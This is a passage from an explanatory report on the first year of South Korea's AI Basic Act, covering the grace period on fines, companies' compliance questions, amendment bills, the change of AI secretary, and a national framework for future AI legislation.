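It is less clear whether the ministry would also fine a company in such a case. Digital Today and Shin & Kim mention the exception only for investigations, while the International Trade Administration and Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* apply it to fines as well. The ministry could legally impose a fine, since the suspension is its own policy and the Act's provisions on fines remain in force.

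According to the public documents, the science ministry made these decisions. Its November release quotes Bae on the decree and does not mention the AI secretary, Ha Jung-woo. ITIF describes the lower-level rules as a ministry-led item at the National AI Strategy Committee's first meeting. Ha called for careful preparation before the Act passed, so his statement does not show whether he supported postponing the duties. These sources do not show that Ha or the presidential office was responsible for the grace period.

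### How close the grace period comes to a moratorium

In September 2025 the ministry wrote, in documents quoted by Min, that the grace period would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That was an exaggeration at the time, because the ministry still planned to investigate companies and order them to correct breaches. The January terms come much closer to a moratorium, because a company that commits an ordinary breach can now expect no investigation, order or fine for at least a year.

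The duties still apply during the grace period, as Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* pointed out while the ministry was working out the terms. Hwang's bill would have suspended them for three years, so a company that failed to tell users about its AI would not have violated the Act. Under the grace period, the same company breaks the law even if the ministry takes no action. The difference matters most after a serious accident, because the ministry can investigate whether a high-impact operator managed its risks and supervised its system. The bill would have suspended both duties.

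Large companies gain little from the suspension of fines, since $21,000 is a minor expense for them. The suspension of investigations helps start-ups more, as they had feared the disruption as well as the penalty. Neither measure clarifies whether a start-up's product counts as high-impact or how much AI editing requires a label. Start-ups must answer both questions to comply with duties already in force.

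## The first year in force

The science ministry spent the Act's first year answering companies' questions and preparing to revise the law. By early December 2026, no fine, investigation or corrective order under the Act had become public, and neither had any decision to end or extend the grace period. This roughly matches the ministry's promise to investigate only cases of serious harm, so there is no public decision showing how it would apply the Act's vaguer provisions to a particular company.

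### What companies asked

The ministry's help desk opened on 22 January at the offices of South Korea's AI and software industry association in Seoul. By late September it had received 461 online consultations, according to the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. Of these, 212 (46 per cent) were about transparency, which includes the labelling duty, and 117 (25 per cent) were about the test for high-impact AI.

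In Startup Alliance's survey before the Act took effect, relatively few start-ups named labelling as the most restrictive provision. Labelling can still produce the most questions because it affects every company that offers generative AI.

Companies that use invisible marks still object to having to add a written or spoken notice. A legal expert told the Electronic Times that the Act itself does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks. The expert suggested placing the labelling duty on model developers, since they have the technical means to embed invisible marks.

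The help desk's figures are a poor measure of compliance. They can count one company several times, they leave out companies that have never heard of the Act, and they don't show what companies did with the advice. At the end of March, ZDNet Korea reported that weekly consultations had dropped to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have found their answers, or the suspension of fines may have made the matter less urgent.

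The help desk also cannot tell a company whether its system is high-impact, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (이, 2026) points out in the column *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. For an official answer, the company has to use the ministry's online confirmation service. Lee advises companies to record the reasons for their own assessment even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove they made one. The number and outcome of confirmation requests would be better evidence of how the test works than the number of consultations.

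### The July amendments

The first changes to the Act after it came into force dealt with promotion and support. According to Edaily, the changes took effect on 21 July. They require public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy, and add provisions for supporting people who are vulnerable in their use of AI. The duty to consider AI first does not oblige a public body to buy it.

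An amended enforcement decree took effect on the same day. The changes created a scheme for confirming AI products and services for public procurement. In *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이, 2026) distinguishes this scheme from the high-impact confirmation. A company that sells patient-ranking software to public hospitals might need both, the procurement confirmation to help sell the software and the high-impact confirmation to find out whether the extra duties apply. The procurement confirmation does not settle the company's regulatory status, though a company could easily assume that it does.

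### Nine bills in six weeks

Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) describes eight of them in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Seven would change what companies or public bodies must do, or what they may do:

| Lead sponsor | Proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party (25 June) | Operators must set limits on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Tightens |
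| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party (26 June) | The Act would state that developers may use training data that is not personal information | Loosens |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party (8 July) | No labelling duty when AI only assists with simple editing, such as colour correction | Loosens |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party (21 July) | Public bodies must review security before using AI, control access and prevent data leaks | Tightens |
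| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party (26 July) | Developers add machine-readable marks, and service providers add marks that people can perceive | Divides the duty |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party (3 August) | The state may designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety | Tightens |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management counts as high-impact | Tightens |

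The eighth bill would build on the July amendments by adding children and adolescents to the groups considered vulnerable in their use of AI and requiring policies to protect them. It would mainly add to the government's duties.

Members of the ruling Democratic Party sponsored bills in both directions, a year after some of their colleagues had tried to postpone most of the Act's duties.

Two of the bills respond to complaints about labelling. Kim Woo-young's would exempt simple AI editing from the labelling requirement, but companies would still have to decide where simple editing ends. Ahn Se-jun gives background generation as an example of the editing to be exempted. Replacing the background of a portrait is routine, but putting a politician in front of a burning building could mislead viewers. The exemption could cover both, unless the rule on realistic fakes still applied to the second.

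Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would make the company best able to add the invisible mark responsible for doing so, much as the legal expert in the Electronic Times suggested. But service providers, which can now choose between a visible mark and a machine-readable one, would have to use a mark that people can perceive. A start-up that builds an illustration tool on another company's model could therefore lose the option of using a machine-readable mark instead.

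Jeon's bill addresses the uncertainty over AI used in personnel decisions other than hiring. Lee Keun-woo thinks AI used in appraisals and promotions may already qualify as high-impact. The bill would remove the doubt for the uses it names and subject some companies to duties they may now believe do not apply to them.

On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public notice and the other seven had gone to the Assembly's science and communications committee. Ahn Cheol-soo's proposal to divide the labelling duty was still under review there in late September, according to the Electronic Times. The committee could merge overlapping bills into a single text, as happened with the original Act.

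### The ministry's own revision

The science ministry had begun its review well before these bills. In late March, two months after the Act took effect, it set up a study group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society. Each division discusses possible changes, and then the whole group tries to reconcile their views. The ministry planned to consult other agencies on the results and pursue changes in the last quarter of 2026.

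ZDNet Korea reported that a smaller group started drafting legal text in September. It includes experts who can examine the law article by article, and leading members of the study group, who were included because written minutes had not conveyed the discussions well enough. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, runs the work. An official there said the group might write two or more versions of an article where opinions were sharply divided. That would keep disagreements visible, but someone would have to choose one version before the ministry could propose a law.

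The drafting group is also considering the bills in the Assembly and two kinds of AI that the Act does not treat separately: agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and physical AI, which acts in the world through machines such as robots. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, explained the difficulty at the AI law and policy forum on 16 November. An agent can make and carry out many decisions in a short time, so it may be hard to find the step that caused an accident. Kim's ZDNet Korea report on the forum gives three of Jeong's proposals:

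- The law should separate the roles of the model's developer and the companies that assemble and run the service, and require records from which investigators can reconstruct an accident.
- It should address models that work properly when supplied but become defective through later training or updates.
- Companies should decide in advance which actions need human approval, because a check after the agent has finished may come too late and approval of every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

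Jeong also said that the Act does too little to help victims obtain compensation, and suggested linking it to existing liability law and insurance. But before lawmakers add a rule for a problem they expect, Jeong wanted them to assess how much the rule would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and society.

The revision gained wider political significance in September, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He proposed outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability. Newsis, a Korean news agency, saw some common ground with South Korea's rules for high-performance AI, which also add safety duties above a threshold. The resemblance is limited because a company in South Korea assesses its own system and does not need an outside evaluator's approval before training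 a stronger one.

### The vacancy and the second AI secretary

The post of AI secretary was vacant for much of this period. President Lee approved Ha Jung-woo's resignation on 28 April so that Ha could stand for the Democratic Party in a parliamentary by-election in Busan on 3 June. Ha had held the post for less than a year, and a cloud industry official quoted by Digital Today called the decision "extremely bewildering" because major government AI projects were unfinished. Ha lost the election. Lim Moon-young, a vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, also left to run for parliament that spring.

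Jang reports that the science ministry took on much of the coordination as well as carrying out policy. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was well placed to coordinate because he was a deputy prime minister and already chaired meetings of ministers on science and technology. But an industry official told Digital Today that Bae could not fully replace the AI secretary within the government.

During the vacancy, the study group met, and the July amendments and the revised decree took effect on time. The ministry could evidently administer the AI Basic Act from day to day without an AI secretary. This is weaker evidence about how much influence the post has when it is filled, since a secretary matters most when ministries disagree or the president has to choose between them.

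On 30 August the presidential office named Lee Hae-min as the next AI secretary and Ha as full-time vice-chair of the committee, a minister-level post. Lee Hae-min took office on 1 September. Nam (2026) notes in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha had returned to government after four months away. Ha promised to coordinate ministries and remove obstacles to industry, such as slow approvals for data centres.

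Lee Hae-min worked at Google for more than 15 years, first in Seoul and later at its American headquarters, before entering the Assembly in 2024 for the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party. ZDNet Korea's profile shows that Lee was interested in both promoting AI and addressing its harms. In January 2026 Lee sponsored a bill to support AI data centres, which the Assembly merged with similar bills and passed in May. On 14 August Lee and a Democratic Party member proposed a levy on companies whose use of AI substantially affects jobs, with the money going to retrain workers and help them find new jobs.

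On the day of the nomination, Lee wrote on Facebook about pursuing the AI Basic Act and the data centre law as a legislator, and described the new job as putting policy into practice so that the public could feel the results. Lee took no position in the post on fines or on the definition of high-impact AI. According to Jang, one industry official worried that the Assembly was losing one of its AI specialists just as it had to amend the Act.

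Lee's clearest documented involvement with the rules came on 2 October, when the council of chief AI officers discussed the committee's draft framework for future AI laws at its first meeting under Lee. Lee promised to see that practical problems were solved, not just to listen to each ministry's report. Park reports that 14 agencies joined the council at the meeting, including the Ministry of Government Legislation, which reviews the government's bills. Its presence made the council a more useful place to discuss the framework. The committee adopted the framework five weeks later, but accounts of the council's meeting do not attribute any of the framework's principles to Lee.

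### A framework for future AI laws

The National AI Strategy Committee adopted the framework on 6 November at its third full meeting, the first since February. Ha chaired the meeting and, the Electronic Times reported, said that ministries should put the AI Basic Act at the centre when they write or amend laws, so that "companies can predict and citizens can feel at ease". The first AI secretary has thus been more visible in the committee's work to shape the Act's future than in public accounts of the enforcement decree.

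The committee wanted to bring order to a rapidly growing number of bills. Members and the government had introduced 477 AI-related bills in the approximately 29 months up to 19 October, compared with 170 during the previous Assembly's four-year term, raising the monthly average to about 4.7 times its earlier level. The count includes any bill to create or amend a law that mentions AI, so it overstates the number of proposed AI regulations. Still, the committee had reason to worry that separate laws would use conflicting definitions or impose the same duty twice.

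Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) sets out the framework's main rules in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, a ministry should amend that law or its lower-level rules before proposing a new law. Rules for companies should preferably clarify existing standards rather than add duties. But the government should legislate quickly when misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

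Defence and national security are the main exception. The AI Basic Act does not cover them, so the committee wants the government to consider a separate law for them first. The committee also left room for separate laws where speed matters to industrial competitiveness, and gave AI data centres as the example. The data centre law that Lee Hae-min helped to start would probably qualify, but the levy on companies that replace workers would need a stronger case for a separate law.

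In *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, Park (박, 2026) describes the framework as something to consult before legislating. The committee will help ministries apply it and check whether they do. But the committee cannot stop Assembly members from ignoring the framework, and members wrote all nine of the summer's amendment bills. Those bills follow the framework's preference for amending existing law, but some fit less well with its preference for clarity over new duties, especially Kim Hyun's rules for agents and Jeon's extension of the high-impact list.

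Kim Sung-won's bill would add controls on models that endanger national security to an Act that, under its defence exception, does not cover national security. The bill and the exception may still be compatible, because regulating a commercial model that criminals could use to attack a power grid is different from regulating the armed forces' own AI. A separate defence law would have to make clear which of these it covers.

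### New guidelines and the end of the grace period

In September the science ministry began revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on operators' duties. It aims to publish the new versions in January 2027, or by mid-year at the latest, and hopes they will reduce confusion in areas such as health care and transport. Seoul Shinmun reported the plan under a headline quoting the view that there was "no room to slow AI".

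New guidelines could give companies clearer examples without action by the Assembly. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "serious effect". Seon wants clearer criteria in the Act or another binding legal text, rather than only in guidelines, because those criteria determine who has duties under the law.

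Some companies are preparing for the uncertainty themselves. According to Kim's report, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said at the November forum that companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" category for services that fall outside the high-impact definition but could still harm consumers. Kang advised them to check for risks from the planning stage rather than leave this to a legal review just before launch.

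On the day of the forum, ZDNet Korea also reported in a headline that the government would refine the AI Basic Act to support innovation by companies. This suggests clearer or lighter rules, but it does not show which of the competing proposals the ministry will adopt or when it will start imposing fines.

The grace period's minimum of one year ends on 22 January 2027. Fines do not start automatically on that date, because the ministry promised "at least" a year and can extend the suspension. If it ended the suspension in January while the new guidelines were delayed until mid-year, companies would face enforcement under guidance that the ministry thought needed revision. That is a good reason to delay enforcing the rules on high-impact AI, but a weaker reason to delay enforcing the simple duty to tell users that a service runs on AI.

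According to Lee Kwang-wook, the EU instead gave companies time by postponing the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027, while its transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Legal duties therefore already apply to a Korean hiring tool that counts as high-impact, though with little risk of punishment, while the corresponding duties under the EU's AI law do not yet apply to a comparable tool in Europe.

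When the ministry begins to impose fines, the first are more likely to be for failing to give notice or appoint a domestic representative than for poor risk management, because the ministry must issue a corrective order before it can fine a company for the latter.
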